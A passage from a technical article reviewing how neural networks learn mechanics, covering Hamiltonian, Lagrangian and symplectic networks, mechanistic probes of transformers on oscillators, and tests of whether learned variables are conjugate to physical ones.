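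Their pendulum test used 40 steps from a single trajectory, covering less than one full swing. A SympNet with 14 adjustable numbers predicted the next 100 points with a typical mean squared error of about 0.00000005. A Hamiltonian network with about 2,000 adjustable numbers had an error of about 0.025. When the time step was 3, roughly half a swing, the Hamiltonian network failed to learn the motion, but the SympNet still predicted it accurately. *Learning Stochastic Hamiltonian Systems via Stochastic Generating Function Neural Network* (2025) extends the symplectic approach to systems with random forces and reports better predictions than a standard method on four such systems.

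A SympNet preserves the structure of Hamiltonian mechanics exactly but never computes a Hamiltonian, so a researcher who looked for an energy among its layers might well find none.

### Correct Lagrangians that no textbook contains

A Lagrangian network's loss depends only on the accelerations, so it is the same for every Lagrangian that gives the right ones. Ober-Blöbaum and Offen (2021) say in *Variational Learning of Euler–Lagrange Dynamics from Data* that, apart from "some obscure cases", the only way to get another such Lagrangian is to rescale L or add the rate of change of a function of position, as with the spring earlier.

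One of the exceptions is the simplest system in mechanics, a particle with no force on it. Let L = f(v), where f is any function of the velocity alone. Then ∂L/∂x = 0 and the Euler-Lagrange equation becomes

f″(v)a = 0.

If a free particle's Lagrangian has the form f(v) and f″ is never zero, the particle's acceleration has to be zero, which is correct. The textbook choice is ½v², but cosh v works just as well. With cosh v, a particle moving at a velocity of 2 has a momentum of about 3.63 instead of 2, but its predicted path is still exactly right. The relativistic Lagrangian, −√(1 − v²), also has this form, so data on free particles moving slower than light can't show whether a network has learned Newton's mechanics or Einstein's.

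The spring has strange Lagrangians too. Consider

L = v⁴/24 + x²v² − 2x⁴.

Its second derivative with respect to v is ½v² + 2x², its mixed derivative is 4xv, and ∂L/∂x is 2xv² − 8x³. Putting these into the formula for acceleration gives

a = −(2xv² + 8x³)/(½v² + 2x²) = −4x.

This is the same spring of stiffness 4, except when the mass sits motionless at the centre and the formula becomes 0/0. This Lagrangian's conserved quantity is half the square of the usual energy. Rescaling the Lagrangian or adding a total time derivative can't turn it into ½v² − 2x², and few physicists would recognise it as describing a spring.

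Searches do return unexpected Lagrangians. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, looked for the simplest polynomial Lagrangian that fitted a trajectory. For a mass on a nonlinear spring they got the textbook expression, up to scale. For a pendulum they got, after rescaling,

L = 8.6x² − 3.0v² − 0.41x²v²,

plus two terms that made no important difference. The usual approximation for a pendulum has a term in x⁴ and none in x²v², but the polynomial that the search settled on allowed no power of x above 2. It predicted the pendulum well all the same. Hills and colleagues found that it approximates a true Lagrangian in the region that the training trajectory explored, so nobody should trust it for much larger swings.

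Some of this freedom is a problem, because a constant L, such as L = 0, allows every path and so predicts nothing. Hills and colleagues guarded against this by penalising any Lagrangian that also fitted a control trajectory the system would never follow. Ober-Blöbaum and Offen added a condition on the momenta that a constant L can't satisfy. Cranmer and colleagues' design has to invert ∂²L/∂v², which has a similar effect.

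The ambiguity persists in recent work. *PHAST* (2026) reports a double-pendulum experiment in which a model with freely learned masses and potential energy predicted trajectories accurately but got the physical parameters wrong. The paper attributes this to gauge freedom. The method in *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) learns a conserved quantity directly from trajectories. The learned quantity can always increase with the true energy but have a different formula, like the squared energy of the spring.

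### The physics inside a scoring rule

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* in 2009 that a program had discovered Hamiltonians and Lagrangians from motion-tracking data "without any prior knowledge about physics". The program generated random formulas, scored them against the data, and bred new formulas from the best ones. Hillar and Sommer (2012) examined the scoring rule in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* and concluded that the claim appears to be false.

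They first showed that the published rule could not have worked for systems with more than two variables. It compares a ratio of rates measured from the data with a ratio computed from the candidate formula, but a few lines of algebra reduce the second ratio to the first for any formula at all. Every candidate therefore gets the same score. Hillar and Sommer then worked out which rule the program had probably used. For a position x with velocity v, it rewards a formula f if

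(∂f/∂v)(dv/dt) ± (∂f/∂x)v = 0.

With a minus sign and f = ½mv² − V(x), the rule becomes m dv/dt = −dV/dx, which is Newton's second law. A program with this rule finds Lagrangians because the rule already contains the mechanics. It finds only Lagrangians with a simple kinetic energy, which might explain why Schmidt and Lipson's program found a Hamiltonian for the double pendulum but no Lagrangian.

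With a plus sign, the condition follows from Hamilton's equations, and any function of H satisfies it, just as H does. In a system with one coordinate, the left-hand side is df/dt, so the rule assumes only that some quantity stays constant. This weakens the objection that the rule already contains the physics it was meant to discover. The rule is Hillar and Sommer's reconstruction, and *Science* rejected their comment. But their proof about the published rule doesn't depend on the reconstruction, and anyone can check it.

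The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) still repeats the original claim that the algorithm worked without prior knowledge of physics. Hills and colleagues were more careful about their own program, and stated plainly that they had embedded the principle of least action in it.

### Which part of the structure helps?

A Hamiltonian network differs from an ordinary one in several ways. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately on simulated pendulums, using rollouts 20 times as long as those in training. They mainly compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which output rates of change and have no further physics built in.

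Neither energy conservation nor symplectic structure explained the success of Hamiltonian networks. Among models with equally accurate trajectories, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs did. A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned H, which may be far from the true energy even when the predicted rates of change are good, because small errors in the slopes of H can add up to a large error in H itself. Penalising a neural ODE for departing from symplectic structure gave no consistent improvement.

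Most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage came from a simpler assumption, that velocity is the rate of change of position. Gruver and colleagues built dx/dt = v into a neural ODE, so the network had to learn only the acceleration, and it nearly matched the Hamiltonian networks on many systems. The Hamiltonian networks still did better when the data came as angles, because the Hamiltonian is then a much simpler formula than the accelerations and so is easier to learn. On simulated robots, which have motors and touch the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs.

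In *Which priors matter?*, Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion on 17 datasets, most of them images. They trained models on sequences of 65 frames and tested them on up to 1,000 steps. On average, a neural ODE trained to predict both forwards and backwards in time did best. On images of two orbiting bodies, its predictions stayed close to the truth for 99 per cent of the test period, compared with 29 per cent for a Hamiltonian model and 34 per cent for a Lagrangian one. The Lagrangian model was also about five times slower to train. But when the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian models learned a dataset well, their long predictions were more consistent.

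*Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a learned Hamiltonian and symplectic steps was more stable than a neural ODE in long simulations. This complicates the evidence above, which suggests that the Hamiltonian part of a Hamiltonian network contributes very little. The researchers trained the models on three bodies attracting one another and ran them for 2,000 steps, 100 times the training length. After 100 steps, the neural ODE's energy error was 8 per cent of the starting energy and the symplectic model's was 40 per cent. By 2,000 steps, the neural ODE's error had passed a million per cent, while the symplectic model's was 710 per cent. The symplectic model was still far from accurate, but its simulation had not blown up.

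The two results are compatible because Gruver and colleagues put the symplectic penalty on the learned rates of change, whereas Wang and colleagues built the structure into the time step and predicted five times further ahead, relative to training. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) cites benchmarks where the integrator and the length of the test mattered as much as the type of model. The form of the Hamiltonian also matters. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) finds that a standard network tends to smooth over fine detail in the energy, and that splitting the energy into interactions between parts of the system gives more accurate forces and longer accurate predictions.

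A model can also stay stable over a long run without having learned how the law depends on its constants. Wang and colleagues trained only on attractive gravity, then made the gravitational constant G negative, which should make the bodies repel. The symplectic model, which received G as an input, stayed closer to the attractive motion than to the repulsive motion at all three negative values tested. A second version, whose potential energy was G multiplied by a learned function of the positions, followed the repulsive motion every time. But that formula reverses the force whenever G changes sign, whatever function the network has learned, so the researchers had supplied the dependence on G and the network learned from the data only how the force depends on the positions.

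## Which formulation does a network adopt when none is imposed?

A Hamiltonian network has to obey Hamilton's equations, so its success doesn't show whether a network without that constraint would arrive at them. Two experiments from MIT, with two authors in common, removed the constraint. In one, a network could assemble an equation of motion from a large stock of ingredients. In the other, the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and then searched inside them for methods that people use.

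### A network that assembles its own equation

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) introduces a network called MASS, which predicts acceleration from position x and velocity v. For each physical system, MASS learns a separate function S(x, v), which could be a Lagrangian, a Hamiltonian or neither. Software then computes the derivatives of S, written as S_x for ∂S/∂x, S_vv for ∂²S/∂v², and so on. MASS can use x, v, S_x and S_v on their own or multiply any of them by one or two factors chosen from S_xx, S_vv, S_xv and their inverses, which gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms.

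Both textbook formulations are in there. Hamilton's equation for the momentum, with velocity standing in for momentum, is a weight of −1 on S_x and nothing else. The Euler-Lagrange equation takes two terms:

a = S_x/S_vv − S_xv·v/S_vv.

Fu and colleagues started with a spring of mass 1 and stiffness 1, so that a = −x. After 10,000 training steps, the mean squared error was 3 × 10⁻⁴. Since x is one of the 172 terms, a single weight of −1 would have solved the problem without any S. But it took 42 weights to make up 99 per cent of the final layer's total size, even though training penalised large weights.

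Counting weights overstates how many different relationships the network has learned, because several terms can be multiples of the same quantity. Suppose the network has learned S = x² + v² + xv. Then S_xx = 2, S_vv = 2 and S_xv = 1 everywhere, so the terms S_xx·x, x/S_vv and S_xv·x are 2x, ½x and x. Any weighted sum of them that equals −x gives the same predictions. Fu and colleagues found that the significant terms fell into three groups: multiples of x, of v and of S_x. They also found that most of the terms were strongly correlated.

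### From Hamiltonian to Lagrangian

Harder systems break some of these ties, because the second derivatives of S no longer have to be constant. Fu and colleagues added another system to the training data every 10,000 steps, first a pendulum, then gravity acting along a line, then a relativistic oscillator. In one network they followed closely, the number of significant terms fell from 20 to 6 for the spring, from 12 to 7 for the pendulum and from 10 to 5 for gravity.

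They repeated the exercise with 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and added two invented systems at the end. The average number of significant terms fell again, but was still above six after all six systems. With each added system, fewer networks had been accurate at every stage. Some that had failed on an easier system recovered when a harder one was added, perhaps because the extra constraints led them to a formula that worked for every system.

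Fu and colleagues determined which theory a network had learned by fitting its S with a weighted sum of the kinetic and potential energies, c₁T + c₂V. They called the network Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs differed. When networks had only the spring or the pendulum to learn, more than 90 per cent were Hamiltonian. From gravity onwards, most were Lagrangian. They conclude that the Lagrangian description is the only accurate one in the space MASS can search.

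### Could the data have decided?

The simpler systems (the spring, the pendulum and the gravity problem) are all separable, which means that T depends only on velocity and V only on position. A network can therefore get the right acceleration with a weight on S_x of −1 if S = T + V, or +1 if S = T − V. The predictions are identical, and so is any penalty on the size of the weights, so the motion of the spring can't explain why over 90 per cent of the networks learned T + V. The likely causes are the starting weights and the training procedure.

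The sign test is also fragile. For a spring, the level curves of T + V are ellipses and those of T − V are hyperbolas, but many of the learned functions had nearly straight level curves, on the border between the two. Networks built to learn a Lagrangian don't reliably reproduce T − V either. In *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026), the Lagrangian learned for an undamped oscillator differs from the textbook one, which the paper attributes to the usual freedom to add terms. In *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), a network trained on motion around a black hole learned a Lagrangian with a slight, incorrect dependence on the orbital angle, and the error didn't show up in the predicted trajectories.

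Fu and colleagues explain the switch to the Lagrangian by noting that MASS receives velocities as inputs, which suit a Lagrangian, whereas a Hamiltonian needs momenta. This is a good explanation for the relativistic oscillator, where momentum and velocity differ. But it can't explain why the switch had already begun with gravity, where the two are equal for a mass of 1.

There is a more awkward problem. In the network that they followed closely, every surviving term they list is x multiplied by second derivatives of S or their inverses. Neither S_x nor the Euler-Lagrange combination is among them. One of the listed terms, x/S_vv, can handle all four systems by itself, with a weight of 1:

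| System | True acceleration | An S for which x/S_vv is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | −x | −½v² |
| Pendulum | −sin x | −½v²·x/sin x |
| Gravity on a line | −x/\|x\|³ | −½\|x\|³v² |
| Relativistic oscillator | −x(1 − v²)^(3/2) | √(1 − v²) |

(The pendulum's S works for swings that stop short of upright.) If anything, the formula is an unusual version of Newton's second law, with x as the force and S_vv as a mass that is negative and changes with the state. It is neither Hamilton's equation nor the Euler-Lagrange equation. Since each system has its own S, the formula can fit almost any acceleration along a line. Nobody has shown that a MASS network uses exactly this formula, but its existence means that the Lagrangian isn't the only accurate description available to MASS in one dimension.

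### The final comparison

Fu and colleagues also looked for the Euler-Lagrange equation in the network's computation. They searched for coefficients that would combine the network's 172 weighted terms into the equation's two terms, and scored the fit with R². For comparison, they did the same with the single Hamiltonian term, −S_x.

| System | R², Lagrangian | R², Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic oscillator | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
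| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

The relativistic oscillator barely distinguishes the two formulations, probably because of the potential energy the paper lists for it, V = ½x²(1 − v²)^(3/2). The negative derivative of V with respect to x is exactly the true acceleration, so a "Hamiltonian" with this V also gives the right answer, although it isn't a Hamiltonian in the ordinary sense because it uses velocities instead of momenta.

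The double pendulum is the best evidence for the Lagrangian. One function has to produce two accelerations at once, which leaves much less room for tricks like x/S_vv, and the gap between the scores is wide. Random pairs of terms usually fitted so badly that R² was negative, so the search can't turn arbitrary terms into a Lagrangian. Even so, the comparison was uneven. Each of the 172 terms had two coefficients that had to add up to 1, which leaves one free choice per term, whereas a single target would leave none. The Hamiltonian also had to be written in terms of velocities again. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates prevent the Hamiltonian from reaching a low loss, so the result is "not extremely surprising". They suggest letting MASS learn its own coordinates and seeing whether it still arrives at the Lagrangian.

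A later design lets a Hamiltonian network train without being given momenta. In *Learning momenta for Hamiltonian-based models*, Puiggros and Phani (2026) put a small network in front of a Hamiltonian one to turn position and velocity into a momentum. The two networks train together on positions, velocities and accelerations. Puiggros and Phani applied the method to a double pendulum, among other systems. They also point out that two training runs on the same data can end with different momenta and different Hamiltonians, both valid. So a Hamiltonian description of the double pendulum remains possible when a network can choose its variables. It is still unknown which description a network would adopt under those conditions, because Puiggros and Phani built Hamilton's equations into theirs.

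### What the networks agreed about

In the MASS paper, Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists do agree. To measure agreement, they took the 172 weighted terms in each of 50 networks and computed their first principal component, the combination that varies most from one state to the next. This quantity mostly rose and fell together in different networks, apart from an occasional reversal of sign.

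But an appendix to the paper reports that, for the four simpler systems, the first principal component is mainly the true acceleration. This is expected because the 172 weighted terms add up to the predicted acceleration. Any two accurate networks would agree by this measure, even if one used only −x and the other worked through the whole Euler-Lagrange equation. The correlations therefore show that the networks make the same predictions, which was already clear from the low loss, but not whether they compute those predictions in the same way.

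### Transformers and "alien physics"

Unlike MASS, a transformer isn't designed with mechanics in mind. It predicts what comes next in a sequence, using attention layers that weight earlier items according to their content. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) asked whether such a network models an oscillator in a way people would understand or develops "alien physics".

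Twenty-five small transformers of different sizes were trained on 5,000 simulated sequences, each with 65 pairs of position and velocity. The frequency and time step varied between sequences, so the transformer had to infer what it needed for its predictions from the earlier pairs. The best models predicted the next pair accurately, even at frequencies outside the training range.

Kantamneni and colleagues first studied a simpler task, y = wx, with a different hidden w in each sequence. A person would compute w from an earlier pair and multiply the new x by it. If the earlier pair is x = 2, y = 6 and the new x is 5, then w = 3 and the answer is 15. But one could also notice that the new x is 2.5 times the old one and multiply 6 by 2.5. This gives the same answer without computing w, so a probe for w could fail on a network that does the task perfectly.

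A network might also store w² or some other function of w. To test for many such functions at once, Kantamneni and colleagues devised a method called a Taylor probe, which searches for any combination a₁w + a₂w² + a₃w³ + … that a weighted sum of the activations can reproduce. Most of the larger models stored w, a few stored something closer to w², and many small models stored neither.

From this exercise they drew four criteria for saying that a network uses a method, each applied to an intermediate, a quantity that the method has to compute along the way:

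1. A probe can read the intermediate from the network's activations.
2. The better a network encodes the intermediate, the better it predicts.
3. The intermediate accounts for nearly all the variation in some layer's activations. To test this, one runs the probe backwards and predicts the activations from the intermediate.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method says it should.

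The fourth condition is by far the hardest to satisfy. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to set w to 0.5 in their 25 practice models, the change worked fully in 4 and partly in 5. Models that stored w² produced outputs corresponding to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, because the two values have the same square.

### Three ways to take a step

Kantamneni and colleagues considered three candidate methods for the oscillator. All three start from a matrix A that turns position and velocity into their rates of change. For the spring of stiffness 4 and mass 1, A has the rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0).

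- A *linear multistep method* adds up the states and rates of change at several earlier times, with fixed weights. Its intermediate is AΔt, where Δt is the time step.
- A *Taylor expansion* uses only the latest state but adds corrections in (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on. The main tests used the cube as the intermediate.
- The *matrix exponential*, e^(AΔt), is what the Taylor expansion becomes when it never stops. It gives the next state exactly.

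For this spring, the matrix exponential has the rows (cos 2Δt, ½ sin 2Δt) and (−2 sin 2Δt, cos 2Δt). If the mass starts from rest at x = 1, multiplying by this matrix with a step of 0.5 seconds gives x = 0.540 and v = −1.683, as in the earlier table. A Taylor expansion up to the cubic term gives 0.5 and −1.667. With a step of 3 seconds, the exact values are 0.960 and 0.559, but the expansion gives −17 and 60. The training data included steps of up to a full period, so an approximate method would have done very badly on some of them.

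The results favoured the matrix exponential on every criterion. In each cell below, the first number is for the undamped oscillator and the second is for one damped lightly enough to keep swinging as its motion decays.

| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding of the intermediate (R²) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with accuracy | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
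| Most variation explained in a layer | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of models where intervention beat guessing | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

Kantamneni and colleagues intervened by replacing a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still predicted better than always guessing the average would. Each rival method passed this weak test in 11 models, but the matrix exponential's errors were about ten times smaller. In two models, the researchers also altered the time step inside the reconstructed activations, and the matrix exponential again best matched the altered motion. They suspect the rival methods scored as well as they did only because their intermediates are related to the matrix exponential. Artificial activations built from the matrix exponential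 alone gave the rivals similar scores on the first and third criteria.

None of this favours Newton's, Lagrange's or Hamilton's formulation. All three give the same matrix exponential, because it only describes how one state leads to the next. The transformers seem to have learned the motion in finite steps, using the variables they were given, and the experiment could not have detected a Lagrangian even if one was present.

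### Methods that were not on the list

The damped oscillator was harder to explain, because all the intermediates together accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Yet the transformers had learned something general. Some that had trained only on oscillators that swing as they decay could also predict heavily damped ones, which return to rest slowly without swinging. The textbook solution has sines and cosines in the first case and only exponentials in the second, so a network that had memorised the first formula should have failed on the second case.

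Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have used a method outside their list, perhaps a new one. They also suggest more ordinary explanations, namely that a decaying motion requires less precision as it dies away and that damping gives the network more numbers to encode. Their criteria can't distinguish between these explanations because each criterion tests for a named intermediate. A network using an unlisted method would therefore look much like one that scored badly for other reasons.

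The undamped result has the same weakness. An undamped oscillator also obeys

x_next = 2 cos(ωΔt)·x_now − x_before,

where ω is its frequency in radians per second. This rule is exact and needs no velocity. For the spring above, ω = 2, and with half-second steps the positions 1 and 0.540 give 1.081 × 0.540 − 1 = −0.416, which is cos 2. The rule was not on the list, since the weights in a multistep method don't depend on the frequency. But the two diagonal entries of the matrix exponential are both cos(ωΔt), so a probe for that matrix would partly succeed on a network that used this rule instead.

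Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied a rule of this kind directly. They gave a minimal transformer only the last two positions of a lightly damped oscillator. Its one attention head (the unit that weighs earlier items) could only take a weighted average of the two and multiply it by a single number. The weights in the average are always positive, so both positions get coefficients of the same sign. At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the correct coefficients are −0.44 and −0.98, and the network reproduced the motion. At 500, the first coefficient has to be positive and the second negative, and the network failed. Adding a second attention head fixed this.

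Duthé and colleagues studied two coupled masses, whose state consists of four numbers. They found that a network could predict one mass's motion from four of its past positions but not from three, and that it didn't need velocities as input. Architecture can affect which description a network adopts as well as its accuracy. In Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), for example, the number of past positions available to a transformer determined whether it encoded forces or the shape of the orbit more accurately.

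### Energy in a language model

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for physical quantities in Qwen3-14B, a language model trained on text and not specifically on mechanics. They described a row of three masses joined by springs, listed the masses' past positions as numbers, and asked the model to continue the list. Its predictions improved as the list grew. Individual activations correlated with the kinetic energy, potential energy and Lagrangian. These correlations were strongest in the middle layers, and were stronger when the prediction succeeded than when it failed.

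Song and colleagues also found that, in successful predictions, the activations most closely related to energy tended to have more influence on the predicted digits. That is better evidence than a correlation alone, although in most of the failures they used for comparison, the model had settled on a nearly constant output. The training text presumably also included a lot of physics, and the prompt named the physical system, so it's hard to say how spontaneous the energy-like activations were.

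The correlation with total energy was less informative because total energy stays constant while the masses move, so an activation that changes from moment to moment can't track it closely. Conservation of energy also makes it hard to distinguish the Lagrangian from the kinetic energy. If T + V equals a constant E, then T − V equals 2T − E, so along any one trajectory an activation that tracked only the kinetic energy would correlate just as well with the Lagrangian.

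## When do two sets of variables describe the same dynamics?

To test whether a network's latent variables describe the same motion as position and momentum, we need a map from one set of variables to the other that takes solutions of one law to solutions of the other. Mathematicians call such a map a conjugacy. There are several grades of conjugacy, and some surprisingly different systems are equivalent under the weakest.

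### Two routes to the same state

Let f be the rule that advances one system by a time step, and g the rule that advances another. An invertible map h from the states of the first system to the states of the second is a conjugacy if

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. On the left, the first system takes a step and h translates the result. On the right, h translates first and then the second system takes a step. If the two routes agree for one step from every state, they agree for any number of steps. In continuous time they have to agree for every length of time.

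We can describe the spring of stiffness 4, released from x = 1, with the variables u = x + v and w = x − v. After half a second, x is 0.540 and v is −1.683, so u = −1.143 and w = 2.223. If we instead convert the starting state first, to u = w = 1, and follow the equations for u and w for half a second, we get the same values.

Types of conjugacy differ in how smooth h must be. In a topological conjugacy, h and its inverse are continuous, so h can stretch and bend the space of states but can't tear it or glue parts together. In a smooth conjugacy, both must also be differentiable everywhere, which rules out infinitely steep stretching. If h is continuous and reaches every state of the second system but merges some states of the first, it is only a semiconjugacy. For example, a semiconjugacy would relate a system of two unconnected springs to a network that tracked only one of them.

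### Where topological conjugacy is too weak

Consider two quantities that decay to zero, one following x' = −x and the other y' = −3y, where the prime means rate of change. The second decays three times as fast. Yet the map

h(x) = sign(x)|x|³

is a topological conjugacy between them. If x starts at 2, it has fallen to 2e⁻¹ = 0.736 after one unit of time, and the cube of that is 0.398. If we cube first, y starts at 8 and falls to 8e⁻³, which is also 0.398.

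This h is not a smooth conjugacy, because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. No other map is a smooth conjugacy either, because a smooth h with a smooth inverse has some nonzero slope c at zero. Very close to zero, such a map approximately multiplies x by c, and cx decays at the same rate as x.

Two systems can be topologically conjugate even if one oscillates and the other doesn't. Suppose every state in a plane moves straight toward the origin, with its distance shrinking by a factor of e each second. Let h rotate each point about the origin by an angle proportional to the logarithm of its distance. That logarithm falls at a steady rate, so the image of a moving state under h turns at a steady rate as it approaches the origin, tracing a spiral. Any two linear systems in the plane are topologically conjugate if all their states decay to rest. By this standard, if a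 damped spring oscillates, a network would have the right dynamics even if it predicted that the spring would return to rest without oscillating.

Conjugacy also preserves the period of any repeating motion, because the state given by h must return to its starting value exactly when the original state does. Frictionless springs of stiffness 4 and 1, each with a mass of 1, repeat every π and 2π seconds respectively, so no conjugacy of any grade connects them.

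### Canonical transformations

A canonical transformation has to preserve something more, the form of Hamilton's equations. With one position q and one momentum p, the test for new variables Q and P uses the Poisson bracket,

{Q, P} = (∂Q/∂q)(∂P/∂p) − (∂Q/∂p)(∂P/∂q),

which must equal 1 at every state. The same expression is the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of the map's derivatives, and it gives the factor by which the map scales small areas. With several positions and momenta, each new position must have a bracket of 1 with its own momentum and 0 with every other new variable.

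The standard example for an oscillator of mass 1 and frequency ω is a pair called the angle θ and the action I (not the action of a path):

q = √(2I/ω) sin θ,  p = √(2Iω) cos θ.

Substituting these into H = ½p² + ½ω²q² gives Iω cos²θ + Iω sin²θ, so H = ωI. It is easiest to check the bracket by differentiating q and p with respect to θ and I, since a map passes the test if its inverse does:

∂q/∂θ = √(2I/ω) cos θ,  ∂p/∂I = √(ω/2I) cos θ,
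∂q/∂I = sin θ/√(2Iω),  ∂p/∂θ = −√(2Iω) sin θ.

The first two multiply to cos²θ and the last two to −sin²θ. Their difference is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, as required.

For the spring of stiffness 4, ω is 2 and the energy is 2, so I = 1. Hamilton's equations become dθ/dt = ∂H/∂I = 2 and dI/dt = −∂H/∂θ = 0. The mass starts at θ = π/2, where q = 1 and p = 0. Half a second later θ is 2.571, which gives q = 0.540 and p = −1.683, the same values found earlier by Newton's method. The action I is also the area enclosed by the spring's path in phase space, divided by 2π. Here the path is an ellipse with half-widths 1 and 2, so its area is 2π and I = 1.

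The choice of I matters for Hamilton's equations. The earlier polar coordinates, x = r cos θ and v = −2r sin θ, give an equally simple law. But H is then 2r², and if we treat r as the momentum that goes with θ, Hamilton's equation gives dθ/dt = 4r instead of the correct 2. The bracket of x and p with respect to θ and r is also 2r instead of 1. Replacing r with r² corrects both. A network that stored r and θ would therefore match the spring's motion exactly, but its variables would not be canonical coordinates.

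A milder failure is Q = q, P = 2p. This map carries every trajectory of the spring to a trajectory in the new variables, but its bracket is 2. The old Hamiltonian, rewritten as P²/8 + 2Q², gives dQ/dt = P/4, which is half the true velocity. Doubling the Hamiltonian to P²/4 + 4Q² corrects this and gives the same Hamiltonian as doubling the spring's Lagrangian did. Rescaling the Hamiltonian can always correct for a constant bracket other than 1, but the new Hamiltonian no longer equals the energy. In this example, it is twice the energy.

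The bracket test doesn't involve H at all, so passing it shows only that two variables form a canonical pair.

### What each kind of map preserves

A fixed point is a state that never changes, and the eigenvalues there give the rates at which small displacements from it grow, shrink or oscillate. A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, and a positive one usually indicates chaos.

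| | Topological conjugacy | Smooth conjugacy | Canonical transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points and their stability | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Periods of repeating trajectories | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Eigenvalues at fixed points | Can change | Kept | Kept |
| Lyapunov exponents | Can change | Kept | Kept |
| Symplectic structure (areas, for one position and momentum) | Can change | Can change | Kept |

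The table applies to smooth canonical transformations that don't depend on time. The row on Lyapunov exponents also requires that h not stretch or shrink distances without limit in the region where the motion takes place. Action-angle variables don't cover the spring's one fixed point, because θ is undefined there.

### Testing a proposed map on data

Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska (2023), in *Testing topological conjugacy of time series*, turned the definition of conjugacy into a numerical test called ConjTest. It needs two recorded series of states and a candidate map h, but no equations:

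1. Take a state in the first series together with its nearest neighbours.
2. Follow this cluster a few steps forward in the first series, then apply h.
3. Go back to the original cluster, apply h, find the closest recorded states in the second series, and follow those forward by the same number of steps.
4. Measure how far apart the two resulting clusters are, average over all starting states, and divide by the diameter of the second series.

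A score near zero means the two routes nearly agree. The simplest trials used a point that moves around a circle by about 0.141 of a turn at each step. A series with the same rotation but a different starting point scored 0.001, and a nonlinearly warped copy scored 0.0 with the correct h. Adding random errors of up to 0.05 to the warped copy raised its score to 0.142. A rotation 0.02 of a turn larger, which is not conjugate to the original, scored 0.201. No natural threshold separates the last two scores, so an intermediate score could come from either a wrong law or noisy data.

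The worst score, 0.586, came from a rotation through twice the angle, with the identity as the candidate map. That score rules out only the identity map. The doubled rotation is semiconjugate to the original through the map that doubles every position on the circle, because 2(x + α) = 2x + 2α. Dłotko and colleagues state that the two systems are not even semiconjugate, but their theorem implies that ConjTest would give the doubling map a score close to zero, given enough data. A second method in the paper, which checks whether neighbours in one series remain neighbours in the other, gave this pair a score of 0.003. That looks like a correct detection of the semiconjugacy, though Dłotko and colleagues treat it as a mistake.

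They also tested a famous chaotic pair. The logistic map sends x to 4x(1 − x), and the tent map sends y to 2y if y is below ½ and to 2(1 − y) otherwise. The conjugacy from the first to the second is

h(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x.

For example, the logistic map takes 0.2 to 0.64. h maps these values to 0.295 and 0.590, and the second is twice the first, as the tent map requires. ConjTest scored this h at 0.0. A topological conjugacy can change the slope at a fixed point. At the fixed point 0, the logistic map has slope 4 and the tent map has slope 2, which is possible because h is infinitely steep there. At the other fixed points, ¾ for the logistic map and ⅔ for the tent map, h is smooth and both slopes are −2.

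ConjTest can also give false positives. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions trace a chaotic, two-winged shape. When Dłotko and colleagues compared its full state with the first variable alone from the same trajectory, the score was 0.0, even though one number can't determine the state. Their h paired values recorded at the same moment, so the two routes agreed automatically. When the values came from a second trajectory, the first variable alone scored 0.236. A list of three successive values of that variable scored 0.010, as low as the second trajectory's full state. Anyone who fits a map between a network and a physical system should therefore test it on trajectories not used in the fitting.

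Even a perfect score on fresh data can't prove conjugacy, because a tiny change in a system's parameters can destroy a conjugacy while leaving any finite recording almost unchanged.

### Learning the map

If nobody has a candidate for h, a program can search for one. Dłotko and colleagues searched among about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ increasing curves on a grid, changing one square at a time to lower the ConjTest score. Starting from a poor guess, x⁵, the search came close to the arcsine curve that relates the logistic and tent maps within 612 steps. The search works only for systems with one variable.

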